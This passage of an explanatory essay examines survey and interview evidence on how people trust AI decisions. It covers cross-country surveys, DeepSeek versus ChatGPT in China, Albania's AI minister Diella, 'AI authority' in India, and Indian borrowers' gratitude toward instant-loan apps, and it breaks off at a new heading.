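Trust in AI doesn't follow the same pattern. Lucau and colleagues' figures on AI come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a 47-country study with about 1,000 respondents each in Romania and Denmark. On a seven-point scale, trust in AI averaged 4.1 among Romanians and 3.8 among Danes. The Romanian sample had more graduates (56% against 45%), which may have raised its score.

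A question about AI in general doesn't specify who is using it, so a Romanian who distrusts parliament has no particular reason to think about parliament when answering. The Danes' greater trust in their institutions does show in another question from the same study, which asked whether people were confident in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest. About 71% of Danes were, compared with about 43% of Romanians, according to figures that Lucau and colleagues read off a chart.

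Yet 47% of Romanians thought current laws and safeguards for AI were adequate, compared with 36% of Danes. Both countries belong to the European Union and share much of the relevant law, so the difference may lie in what people expect from it. It is also hard to generalize from two countries, because the same country would come out ahead on two unrelated questions about half the time. The OECD's finding that country-level trust is a poor guide to optimism about government AI is based on many more countries.

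### A domestic and a foreign chatbot in China

Comparing two systems within one country avoids some of these problems. In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China between February and April 2025, and each person rated both DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and ChatGPT, an American one.

The researchers measured two kinds of trust on five-point scales. Cognitive trust is the belief that a system is competent and reliable, and affective trust is closer to an emotional bond, such as feeling that the chatbot understands one's needs. They also asked about trust in the government, particularly in its AI policies and the officials responsible for them. The table gives the scores at low and high trust in government, meaning one standard deviation below and above the average:

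| | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust, low trust in government | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive trust, high trust in government | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Affective trust, low trust in government | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Affective trust, high trust in government | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

DeepSeek's advantage over ChatGPT nearly disappears among people with little trust in the government. Huang and colleagues suggest that users who trust the state also see a domestic system that operates under its rules as legitimate. They also expected that distrustful users might turn to ChatGPT because it seems independent of those rules. The results offer little support for this, since ChatGPT only roughly matches DeepSeek among these users.

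People who trusted the government also gave higher scores to ChatGPT, even though the Chinese government does not run it and restricts its use. This probably reflects a trusting outlook or a tendency to answer agreeably. Between low and high trust in government, affective trust rises by 0.48 points for DeepSeek and 0.14 for ChatGPT. Subtracting the ChatGPT rise leaves about 0.34 points specific to DeepSeek.

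Those 0.34 points may still be too high, since caution about criticizing the state could inflate the scores participants gave both the officials and the domestic chatbot. The participants were also unusual, since many were young students and all had recently used a foreign AI product, which often requires special software to get around restrictions. DeepSeek comes from a private company, so the study shows trust in a state extending to a product that the state regulates. A study of a benefit agency's own software would be a more direct test.

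### Trusting the chatbot but not the company

Distrust of an organization doesn't always carry over to its AI. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research organization, asks people around the world about AI in a series of online discussions called Global Dialogues. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 55% of people trust AI chatbots but only about 34% trust AI companies.

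In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, people rated how far they trusted chatbots to act in their best interests and how far they trusted companies to do what is right. These are different standards, so some of the 21-point difference may come from the wording. Still, many people seem to trust chatbots more than the companies that can change the chatbots' behavior overnight.

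The project's best-known figure, as the Index words it, is that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, but respondents don't seem to have been asked to compare the two. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives separate figures for the fourth round: 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. The share who trusted the chatbot but not the officials could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 58%, depending on how many people trusted both.

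Two lower figures, 50% and 38%, come from the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*. The figures measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Trust their chatbot to act in their best interests | About 1,050 people in round four, May 2025 |
| 50% | The same | Three rounds combined, March to August 2025, with 3,076 responses |
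| 38% | Think AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives | The same three rounds |

The 58% comes from round four, one of the three rounds behind the 50%. If the project counted trust the same way each time, the other two rounds must have averaged about 46%, so 58% was unusually high. The 38% is the only figure in the table from a direct comparison with government, and it is well short of a majority. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* gives it as 37%. People evidently trust a chatbot to be helpful more readily than they want it to replace a government's judgement.

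The sample probably makes trust in chatbots look more common than it is. According to Banks (2025) in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, the research company Prolific recruited about 1,000 people for each round and matched world regions to their share of the global population. Southeast Asia, for example, has 8.5% of the world's people and supplied 8.5% of participants. In regions where participants were hard to find, people from any country could join on a first-come, first-served basis. Participants needed internet access and had to be willing to spend half an hour discussing AI online in one of seven languages, so a farmer who has never used a chatbot had little chance of taking part. About half of the participants already used AI daily by choice.

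### Weighing the deployer against the official

A simple expression can show how distrust produces opposite results. It is an illustration devised here, and no study has tested it:

preference for AI = *A* + *bD* − *H*

*A* is a person's trust in the AI itself, *D* is their trust in its deployer, and *H* is their trust in the human official who would otherwise decide. The weight *b* is how much the deployer matters to their view of the AI. All three kinds of trust use the same scale, and a higher total means a stronger preference for the AI.

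Suppose the stallholder reads about corruption at her bank, and her trust in its manager (*H*) and in the bank itself (*D*) each falls by 2 points. The fall in *H* raises the total by 2 and the fall in *D* lowers it by 2*b*, a net change of 2 − 2*b*. The AI therefore gains 1 point with a customer whose *b* is 0.5 and loses 1 point with a customer whose *b* is 1.5, though they differ only in how much they care who runs the software.

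More generally, if *D* falls by *d* and *H* falls by *h*, the AI gains *h* − *bd*. The experiments on human bias mostly lowered *H* and left *D* unchanged, so the algorithm gained. The OECD asked about government AI without offering an official as the alternative, so the answers mainly reflect *A* and *bD*, and distrust counted against the AI. The Global Dialogues suggest that *b* is fairly small for chatbots, perhaps because people judge them by their own daily use.

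The expression also suggests why people in a trusting country may be lukewarm about government AI. Danes who trust the state have a high *D* but also a high *H*, so they may see no need to replace their officials. Lucau and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy PwC in which 40% of Danes were comfortable with AI recommendations in job applications and customer service, but only 15% in law and public case handling.

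I expect *b* to be larger when the deployer can alter the result or profits from a wrong one, and smaller when outsiders can check the system. Few people can test the software themselves, so giving weight to the deployer is often sensible. But it can also mislead them, since an honest agency may run an inaccurate system, and a benefit claimant who rejects everything from a corrupt ministry may reject a correct calculation.

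The expression treats *A* and *D* as separate, but the British and Japanese results leave open the possibility that trusting a government makes people think better of AI itself. No one in these surveys was asked to choose between an official and an AI run by the same institution, so the results can't be used to estimate *b*.

### Albania's AI "minister"

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the remedy for corrupt officials, and prosecutors later accused the leaders of the agency that built it of corruption. Diella began as a chatbot in January 2025, and on 11 September Rama announced that it would become minister for public procurement. The law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) reports his promise of public tenders "100% free of corruption".

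Rama, Albania's prime minister, argued for Diella by pointing to the failings of people, as the stallholder did with the branch manager. He said it has no personal interests and "no cousins, because cousins are a big issue in Albania", according to Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister*.

He had reason to think it would appeal to voters. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) report *Presentation of “Trust in Governance 2023” Opinion Poll Findings* found that 25.5% of Albanians polled trusted political parties, 29.1% parliament and 33.4% the courts. In UNDP's *Opinion Poll 2023* (2024), 29.9% of people who had used local government services that year said they had paid a bribe to an official. *H* in the expression was therefore low, but *D* was probably low too, because Diella belongs to the same state.

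Diella's role in tenders has stayed vague. A month after the announcement, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found it still greeting users of the government's online portal with simple answers. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reported that the government had promised to make Diella's decisions auditable but had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders. Economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj has since said she aims to introduce AI in procurement by autumn of the following year, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, from the Albanian government's Media and Information Agency. The news site 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama has also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella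 in a new procurement system.

Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella. They accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews, which cites the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The agency's director and deputy director face charges, and Tirana Times reports that both were placed under house arrest. As of August 2026, nobody had been indicted, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. By Diella's first anniversary as minister, the investigation had reached the Paraguayan press, in ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

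The allegations could make people think better or worse of Diella. They suggest that human officials rig tenders, which lowers *H* and strengthens Rama's argument, but they also implicate the agency that developed Diella, which lowers *D*. Albanians who think of Diella as a neutral machine might want it in charge sooner, while those who ask who controls its data and settings might conclude that favoritism has moved to the people who run Diella.

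It is hard to know which reaction is more common. Social Europe's *Albania’s AI Minister Cannot Fix What Citizens No Longer Trust* reports that many Albanians see the appointment as an empty gesture from a government they distrust, but the article is commentary, not a poll. The UNDP figures predate Diella. The system's role in tenders is still only a plan, so there is no record of accepted or disputed decisions to study.

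In 2023, according to the UNDP poll, 60.3% of Albanians trusted the special prosecution office for corruption and organized crime, compared with 33.7% for the ordinary prosecution service. People who distrust most of the state can evidently make an exception for a body they see as different, so they might also trust an AI more if such a body ran it. A pollster could test this by telling half of a sample that AKSHI runs Diella and the other half that an independent body does, then asking everyone to choose between Diella and a procurement official.

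## What culture explains: AI authority in India and comparisons between countries

Edi Rama promoted Diella by criticizing human officials. Many people in India seem ready to accept AI decisions without such an argument, and without knowing much about how well the system works. Kapania and colleagues, who interviewed 32 people there and surveyed 459, called this "AI authority." Later surveys have ranked India near the top internationally for trust in AI.

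Religion, respect for hierarchy or some other part of Indian culture might explain the gap between countries. The gap could also have simpler causes, such as which Indians answer online surveys and whether they have a good doctor or bank to use instead of AI. The evidence so far supports the simpler explanations better, although they don't account for the whole gap.

### Four attitudes towards AI

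Kapania and colleagues asked people about imagined AI systems that assess loans, give financial advice, diagnose illness or find a hospital, all tasks where a mistake could do serious harm. Many participants still deferred to AI much as a patient defers to a doctor, although a patient can check that a doctor has a degree and a licence.

People can yield to AI authority without overtrusting a system. A borrower who assumes that lending software must be right, knowing nothing of its record, yields to AI authority even if she is lucky and the software turns out to be excellent.

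The researchers identified four attitudes that go with AI authority: faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude. The stallholder could show any of them after the software refuses her loan. If she has faith, she thinks the refusal must be correct because computers don't make mistakes. If she is forgiving, she suspects a mistake but excuses it because the technology is new and will improve. If she blames herself, she thinks she entered her income incorrectly. If she is grateful, she remembers that the same app lent her money last year when no bank would, so complaining seems unfair.

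These attitudes can stop people from learning from errors. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had watched a model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, became less willing to use it. But a borrower who blames herself when something goes wrong doesn't count it against the software. Kapania and colleagues warn that such tolerance could lead to irreversible harm and urge developers to reconsider how they measure success. For instance, a lender that judged its software by the number of complaints would think it nearly faultless if most customers blamed themselves.

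Kapania and colleagues trace AI authority to factors outside the AI systems. Participants had poor experiences with institutions and good experiences with earlier technology, and they often had nobody who could help instead. They had also heard optimistic public talk about AI. Only that talk is cultural in the usual sense, and none of the four factors is unique to India. A Nigerian who deals with a corrupt local office and has no doctor nearby would have much the same reasons to accept AI.

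The study also had no participants from other countries, so it can describe how people in India think about AI but can't show that they are more inclined to accept AI authority than people elsewhere.

### What the 79% figure counts

The study's best-known figure is that 79.2% of survey respondents accepted AI decisions. It comes from a general question and counts everyone who answered "moderately accepting" or higher, so it groups lukewarm respondents with enthusiastic ones. If "moderately" was the third of five options, the average answer could have been anywhere from 2.58 to 4.38. It would be lowest if all who accepted AI decisions chose "moderately" and everyone else chose the bottom option, and highest if both groups chose the most favourable option open to them.

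The questions about particular decisions are more informative. Average acceptance ranged from 3.36 out of 5 for hiring, which is still fairly high, to 3.87 for choosing a route. It is sensible that hiring scored lowest, because a rejected candidate may lose a job and never learn that the software was wrong, whereas a driver soon notices a bad route and loses only a few minutes.

The 79.2% also looks less remarkable next to figures from elsewhere. Gillespie and colleagues counted acceptance in a similar way in their 47-country survey and found that 72% of people accepted AI at least moderately, including 84% in emerging economies and 65% in advanced ones. Only 33% overall accepted AI "highly" or "completely". The two surveys used different questions in different years, but the Indian figure isn't proof of an unusual national attitude.

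Kapania and colleagues recruited their survey respondents from an online panel and included only people who had heard of AI, which leaves out the Indians with the least experience of technology. The survey measured acceptance but didn't test whether anyone followed a wrong output, so it can't show overtrust. The case for AI authority rests mainly on the interviews, which are better evidence of how people reason than of how common that reasoning is.

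### India among 47 countries

The 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues allows a more direct comparison. The researchers surveyed 48,340 people between November 2024 and January 2025. Each person answered questions about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources or AI in general, chosen at random. The accountancy and consulting firm KPMG helped fund the work, but the university team ran it independently.

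This survey defines trust as willingness to rely on an AI system's output and to share information with it. In India, 76% of people were at least somewhat willing, second only to Nigeria's 79%. The figure was 57% across the emerging economies and 39% across the advanced ones. Finland had the lowest, at 25%.

The table gives average scores for nine of the countries. The last column is the share of respondents with a university degree.

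| Country | Trust in AI (1–7) | Acceptance (1–5) | Expected benefits (1–5) | Perceived risks (1–5) | Have a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 5.3 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 78% |
| India | 5.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 87% |
| China | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 76% |
| Brazil | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 48% |
| Norway | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 61% |
| Colombia | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 44% |
| United States | 3.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 56% |
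| Japan | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 57% |
| Finland | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 35% |

Broad cultural labels predict these scores poorly. Norway and Finland are neighbours with similar welfare states, yet they differ by 1.2 points on trust, twice the gap between Brazil and the United States. China and Japan, which people often group together as societies that respect authority, differ by 1.5 points. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that Norwegians trust AI partly because many have training in it and use it at work, neither of which has much to do with Norwegian culture.

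Attitudes can also change faster than culture does. The team had surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By the second survey, the share of people willing to rely on AI had fallen from 52% to 43%, and in Brazil the share who felt worried about AI had risen from 49% to 75%.

The order of the countries was steadier. India, China, Brazil and South Africa had the four highest scores for willingness to rely on AI in both surveys, even though all four scores fell. Culture might help explain why these countries kept scoring higher than the others, but so might anything else that changes slowly, such as average income or the age of the population.

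### Nervous Indians who trust AI

A more recent survey of India by the market research company Ipsos (2026) found that people were both trusting of AI and uneasy about it. It reports that 80% of respondents trusted AI not to discriminate and 63% fully trusted it to deliver without their needing to check the output. Across the countries surveyed in Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), 54% of people trusted AI not to discriminate, while 45% trusted other people not to.

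Ipsos titles its Indian results "Trust, but Verify" and describes users who treat AI as an assistant and apply their own judgement. That is a generous reading, because nearly two-thirds of them said they saw no need to verify. They may still check anything important, but the survey didn't record what they did.

About 80% of the Indian respondents were excited about AI and 63% were anxious, so at least 43% must have been both. Since 63% also trusted AI's output without checking it, at least 26% must have done so despite being anxious about AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that people in other countries are often both excited and nervous too. People can be uneasy about a power they regard as legitimate, so anxiety is compatible with AI authority, but it fits poorly with the idea that people simply believe AI is always right.

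Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses earlier Ipsos data to show that the share of Indians who were nervous about AI had already risen by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise in any country surveyed. Excitement rose by only 2 points.

Stanford HAI also reports a survey that asked whether it was more important to advance science and medicine through AI or to protect industries through regulation. In India 54% chose protecting industries, compared with 41% globally. The question was about AI's effects on industries, so the answers are weak evidence of whether Indians expect AI to make mistakes. But people who trust AI's answers evidently don't always want it to spread without limits.

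These figures describe a small part of the country's population. Ipsos interviewed 1,000 people online, all from the most affluent class in the system Indian market researchers use to sort households.

### Who answers the surveys

People who answer online surveys in poorer countries tend to be richer, younger, more urban and better educated than the general population. In the 47-country survey, 87% of Indian respondents had a degree. Across all countries in the survey, 52% of people with a university education trusted AI, compared with 39% of those without. The gap between income groups was wider, with 69% of people who placed themselves in the high-income group trusting AI, compared with 32% of those in the low-income group.

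A rough calculation shows how much the surplus of graduates could matter. If graduates are *g* points more likely to trust AI than other people, a sample overstates national trust by

*g* × (graduates' share of the sample − graduates' share of the population).

If 15% of Indian adults have degrees, and *g* is 13 points, as in the survey as a whole, then the survey overstates trust in India by 13 × (0.87 − 0.15), or about 9 points. Correcting for this would lower the figure from 76% to 67%. For the correction to lower it to the survey's overall average of 46%, Indian graduates would have to be about 42 points more trusting than other Indians, so education alone seems unlikely to explain the difference.

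Gillespie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion because the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education. However, the adjustment is reliable only if non-graduates in the sample resemble those outside it. Fewer than 150 of the Indian respondents lacked a degree, and all of them were comfortable enough with technology to fill in a survey online. Adjusting their answers cannot recover the views of people who have never been online, such as some farm labourers.

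The survey probably reached the Indians and Nigerians who use AI most. More than 80% of employed respondents in those two countries said they regularly used AI at work, against about half in most North American and European countries. Stanford HAI notes that in data on whole populations, by contrast, AI adoption rises strongly with national income per person. Across the survey as a whole, people who used AI more also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.48.

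Indian respondents were 38 years old on average and Japanese respondents were 53. Some of that gap reflects India's younger population. Younger people were also more likely to trust AI, with 51% of those aged 18 to 34 trusting it compared with 38% of those aged 55 and over. Any part of the difference in trust that comes from India's younger population is a real difference between the countries, but it will shrink as India gets older.

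### Whether some countries just agree more

A tendency to agree with survey questions could also raise a country's scores. If Indians gave higher answers to everything, they would report more trust in AI and more concern about its risks. In the table, India scores 1.4 points above the United States on trust and 0.9 points above on expected benefits, but the two countries score the same on perceived risks. Colombia seems to fit this explanation better, because it scores well above the United States on both benefits and risks.

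The comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that a tendency to agree raised India's trust figures. Indians might be both less concerned about AI than Americans and more inclined to agree when surveyed. These two tendencies could cancel out on the question about risks and add up on the question about trust. But a tendency to agree can't explain the general pattern, because it would have raised reported worry as well as optimism. In the emerging economies, 82% of people felt optimistic about AI and 56% felt worried, while in the advanced economies more than 60% felt worried.

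People also tend to judge themselves against those around them, which psychologists call the *reference-group effect*, and this could hide differences between countries. A woman in Delhi whose friends all use AI every day may describe her acceptance of it as moderate, while a woman in Helsinki with the same attitude calls hers high. Average scores for India and Finland would then be closer together than people's real attitudes are.

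### Growth and scarce services

People whose lives have improved alongside new technology have some reason to expect that more of it will help them. Ipsos links affluent Indians' ease with AI to the spread of digital payments, mobile banking and online shopping, and Kapania and colleagues similarly pointed to earlier technology. In the 47-country survey, 82% of people in emerging economies had experienced or seen benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced ones. Trust based on such experience is at least partly justified, but a payment app that works well is weak evidence that an AI system can diagnose cancer reliably.

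Economic growth explains some countries' places in the ranking better than others. Japan, where growth has been slow for decades, is near the bottom. But Nigeria is first, even though incomes there have done poorly over the past ten years. The surveys didn't include a question about whether people's lives had improved, so they can't show whether growth explains the ranking.

Weak services could also make AI attractive. In a village with no doctor, a diagnostic app can be worth using even if it is worse than a doctor. Gillespie and colleagues suggest this may be one reason people in emerging economies see more benefits from AI. They also found that 66% of people there had experienced or observed AI making things fairer, against 43% in advanced economies, one of the largest differences for any benefit. That would make sense if many people in emerging economies were comparing AI with officials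 who had treated them badly.

This explanation has two difficulties. Healthcare was the most trusted use of AI in 42 of the 47 countries, including many with plenty of doctors. Gillespie and colleagues also attribute that partly to people's trust in medical professionals, so they explain enthusiasm for medical AI by trust in doctors in one place and by a lack of doctors in another. Both could be true, but to test them researchers would need to compare places that differ in little except their health services, such as neighbouring districts with and without a clinic.

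The other difficulty is that poor people usually suffer most from weak services, yet low-income respondents trusted AI least. Perhaps they had seen less of what it can do, since 47% of them used AI tools, compared with 88% of people with high incomes. They may also accept AI decisions without trusting them because they can't afford an alternative. In either case, weak services would affect whether people accept AI decisions more than whether they trust them.

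### Deference to hierarchy

Anything these explanations don't account for might be due to culture in a stricter sense, meaning values that members of a society share and pass on. Two values that often come up are *power distance*, the extent to which people accept that some have more power than others and should be obeyed, and *collectivism*, the tendency to put the interests of one's family or group before one's own.

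A good test would measure these values in individuals and check whether they predict acceptance of AI among people with similar incomes, education and experience of technology. The 47-country ranking can't replace such a test. Gillespie and colleagues' model explains 79% of the variation in trust using people's knowledge of AI, the benefits they expect, the risks they perceive, and their confidence in laws and in the organizations that use AI. The model doesn't include power distance or collectivism.

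Culture may still matter, because values could affect trust through the factors in the model. For example, someone brought up to respect authority may have more confidence in the organizations that use AI. Confidence in laws and organizations was by far the strongest influence in the model, but this confidence includes the belief that organizations will use AI in the public interest. That belief is so close to trusting AI that a strong link is unsurprising.

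Deference to authority could make people more or less willing to accept AI decisions. A customer who respects authority may obey the software because the bank has approved it, but she may also respect the bank manager and dislike seeing software replace him. In Bigman and colleagues' experiment with hospitals, the Black participants who gave doctors less authority liked the algorithm more. Deference seems likely to increase acceptance of AI when a respected person recommends it and reduce acceptance when AI competes with that person. An experiment could test this by telling half the participants that a senior doctor endorses a diagnostic system and the rest that it replaces him.

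Collectivism could also either raise or lower acceptance of AI decisions. People who put the group first might accept a system that serves most people well, even if it disadvantages them personally. But they might also object to lending software that ignores what a borrower's family has done for the neighbourhood, which a local lender would know about.

### Thinking about God

*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) tested the effect of religion more directly, in eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants. When people had God in mind, they relied less on human recommenders and were more willing to consider recommendations from AI. This held for a range of choices, including food, entertainment, mutual funds and dental procedures.

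The proposed explanation is that thinking about God makes humans seem small, so human advice loses some of its advantage over a machine's. Cutright added that religious people in the studies generally liked AI recommendations more than non-religious people did, and suggested that companies might introduce such recommendations in religious areas first. If this were right, it could help explain high acceptance in countries such as India and Nigeria, where most people are religious.

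In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) closely replicated the five experiments that the original team had run online and did not find the effect of thinking about God. Moore had earlier worked with Logg on algorithm appreciation, and his co-author Joseph Simmons had worked with Dietvorst on algorithm aversion.

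FORRT's database of repeated experiments lists *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* as a failure to replicate. The first four correlations between thinking about God and relying on AI were 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00. With two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.03 means their averages differ by about 0.06 standard deviations, which is too small to matter much in practice and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

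Moore and colleagues didn't repeat the other three experiments and couldn't say why their results differed from the originals. Those three might still be sound, but after five failures it would be unwise to rely on them. The failures don't show that religion is irrelevant, because a brief reminder of God is very different from a lifetime of belief. The comparison between religious and non-religious people doesn't depend on reminders, but it has its own weakness, since the two groups may also differ in age, education and where they live.

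### Caste, religion and training within India

Attitudes can vary a good deal even among privileged young people in one country. Researchers surveyed 192 students at two of India's top-ranked institutions, one for technology and one for law. The students read about six AI tools and rated their support for each from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). One tool detected skin cancer and another filtered hate speech. Two used face recognition, one to prevent theft at cash machines and the other to prevent fare evasion on the metro. The last two helped judges make decisions, one of them specifically on bail.

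Technology and law students both disliked the courtroom tools. Technology students gave every other tool an average rating of 3 or more, while law students gave every tool except cancer detection an average below 3. Both groups were highly educated, which the 47-country survey linked to greater trust, but the law students had also learned reasons to object. Many of their comments mentioned free speech, state surveillance or a court judgment that sets out when the state may limit privacy. However, sceptical people may be more likely to study law.

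The students read about each tool's risks as well as its benefits, which probably made them more cautious than respondents to a general survey. The researchers told a random half of the students that the tools came from a public body and the other half that they came from private companies. Students generally supported the public tools more, mostly because they distrusted companies' motives.

Hindu students supported face recognition in metro stations more than other students did. Only a few students from minority religions commented on face recognition, but all of them opposed it, especially at cash machines. They worried about surveillance and a database nobody could leave. One argued that the technology was particularly dangerous because minorities are already disproportionately criminalized.

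Support for a different tool, AI that filters online content, was related to caste, the system of hereditary groups that has long ranked people in Indian society. Students from historically disadvantaged castes supported it more. Many of their comments mentioned the need to curb hate speech, and the researchers suggest that these students suffer more abuse online.

Both results are tentative because the researchers made 30 comparisons, looking at five characteristics (religion, caste, age, gender and home town) across six tools. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two apparent links in that many comparisons. The caste result met only that threshold, while the religion result met a stricter 1% threshold.

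If the results hold up, they suggest that students judged each tool by what it would do to people like them. A student can have good reason to oppose a face database they expect the police to misuse, or to want a filter for the abuse they receive online, without holding any general belief about whether AI is trustworthy. However, the students were all volunteers, and most came from well-off urban families. Poorer members of the same castes and religions, who depend more on public services and have fewer ways to avoid them, might judge the tools differently.

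## Obligation and gratitude: borrowers and instant-loan apps

People may also go along with an automated decision because they feel indebted to whoever runs the system. *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (Ramesh, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes this among people in India who used phone apps that pay out small loans within minutes. Many saw the app as a friend, and very few criticized it, although they knew some lenders harassed borrowers.

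The researchers interviewed 16 men and 13 women, mostly from the southern states of Karnataka and Tamil Nadu. Nineteen had low or lower-middle incomes and ten had middle incomes. They included tailors, carpenters and taxi drivers, and all 29 had lost significant income during the COVID-19 pandemic. The phone or video interviews lasted 55 minutes on average.

### How the apps score people

The loans often range from 500 to 100,000 rupees (about $7 to $1,500) and are aimed at people whose credit records are too thin for a bank. The apps therefore use other data, and their privacy policies mention an applicant's location, phone model, reference contacts and text messages about money, among other things. A machine learning model trained on such data estimates the risk that the applicant won't repay.

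Chandran reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation that algorithms in India also scan social media activity and calling patterns, and that one credit information firm uses more than 10,000 data points. A researcher told Chandran that counting a person's phone contacts would probably favour men, because Indian men have greater social mobility than women. A woman with few contacts could get a low score even if she always repays her loans.

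### How a loan becomes a favour

One borrower (P3) had taken a loan of 2,000 rupees ($27) from a local moneylender, who charged 500 rupees in interest for a month and harassed P3 for the money. P3 then turned to an app, which gave three months to repay and charged 300 rupees in interest.

Other participants had similar trouble with banks and relatives. Banks asked for guarantors, home visits and documents that some participants had never had. When one woman asked relatives to help with her child's school fees, they told her to move the child to a free public school, which she found demeaning. Apps spared people these conversations, and one woman got her money in five minutes. CGAP's *Digital Credit* reports that phone loans also spared borrowers in East Africa harassment, corruption and social pressure.

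These borrowers resemble the stallholder who prefers software to a biased branch manager. One participant, P8, praised the app for ignoring caste, religion and skin colour. But the borrowers also felt they had received a favour that they had to return.

Borrowers reciprocated partly by accepting harsh terms. For a first loan of 500 rupees, P3 agreed to possible legal action, home visits and a penalty of eight rupees a day. That penalty is 1.6% of the loan per day, or 48% over 30 days. P3 saw no room to negotiate: "you have to say okay to all these things." Participants believed that someone who offers money in hard times is entitled to set the conditions. Almost all thought a borrower must repay regardless of the terms, and many equated default with cheating.

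Borrowers also handed over personal data and paid high fees, which some defended. One man said the fees helped the company pay its staff, and that he wouldn't recommend the app to anyone who didn't intend to pay.

The apps offered bigger loans to borrowers who repaid. P3's limit rose from 500 rupees to 1,000 after the first repayment, and some apps presented such increases as game levels to unlock. Another borrower, P23, took each increase as a sign of the lender's confidence and hurried to accept it. P23 borrowed from friends to repay an app, then from another app to repay the friends, and at one point owed money to four apps.

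Unlike P3, other participants described harassment by an app. One lender sent P4's photograph and loan details to friends and family on WhatsApp. P4 lost friends and a job, and attempted suicide. Participants knew that such things happened, yet most still excused the platforms. P8 said "We cannot find fault with the app" because it had helped when everyone else refused.

Many blamed themselves instead. A predatory lender had abused P23, who regretted not having thought about how to repay in difficult times. A woman whose application was rejected without explanation suspected she had made a typing mistake, because she was sure her record was good enough for a loan. People who felt ashamed were less likely to tell friends or seek help, so the lenders rarely had to answer for what they had done.

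### Data as a pledge

Several participants disliked giving an app their contacts, photographs and location, but all of them had done so or were willing to. One woman feared hackers but needed the money. She reasoned that people pledge papers for a home loan and gold for a gold loan, so a digital borrower must pledge information. Others saw sharing data as a test of honesty that only someone planning to cheat would fear.

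Personal data is unusual collateral. A borrower who repays a gold loan gets the gold back, but she can't check whether a lender has kept a copy of her contact list. A lender can sell gold if the borrower defaults, whereas a contact list protects a predatory lender largely because the lender can use it to shame her. The people on the list bear part of that risk without having agreed to it.

Sometimes people give loan apps their personal data and get no loan in return. *The Cost of Convenience* (2026) analysed 434 loan apps from Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines, and found that several transmitted data such as contacts, text messages and location before the user had signed up. *A Decade of Privacy-Relevant Android App Reviews* (2024) examined reviews from people who wanted an app to delete their data, most of whom had applied for a loan unsuccessfully.

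### Whether the gratitude is reasonable

P3 may have had good reason to be grateful. The moneylender charged 25% for one month. If the app also lent 2,000 rupees, its interest of 300 rupees over three months was only 5% a month. But Ramesh and colleagues don't give the size of the app's loan, and on 500 rupees the same interest would be 20% a month, not much less than the moneylender's rate.

Fees complicate the comparison. Platforms often withheld 20–25% of a loan at payout and then charged interest of 15–35%, presumably per year. If *f* is the share withheld and *r* is the interest over the life of the loan, as a share of its full amount, the cost per rupee received is

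(*f* + *r*) / (1 − *f*).

Suppose an app lends 5,000 rupees, withholds 20% and charges 24% a year. A borrower who receives 4,000 rupees and repays 5,300 after three months has paid 32.5% of what she received. P3's moneylender, at 25% a month, would have charged 75%. If she repays after one month, the app costs 27.5%, slightly more than the moneylender. Some apps lend for as little as 15 days, so gratitude makes more sense for some borrowers than for others.

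*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022), a randomized evaluation in Nigeria, provides better evidence on whether such loans help. It found no substantial harm to borrowers and a substantial improvement in how they felt about their lives. It also cites a study in Kenya that found small but generally positive effects, particularly on households' ability to cope with shocks. These results are averages, which could easily look good even if a small number of borrowers were badly harassed. Borrowers also pay for their loans, so they have no reason to put up with abuse even when the loan is a good deal.

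### Borrowers who resent the apps

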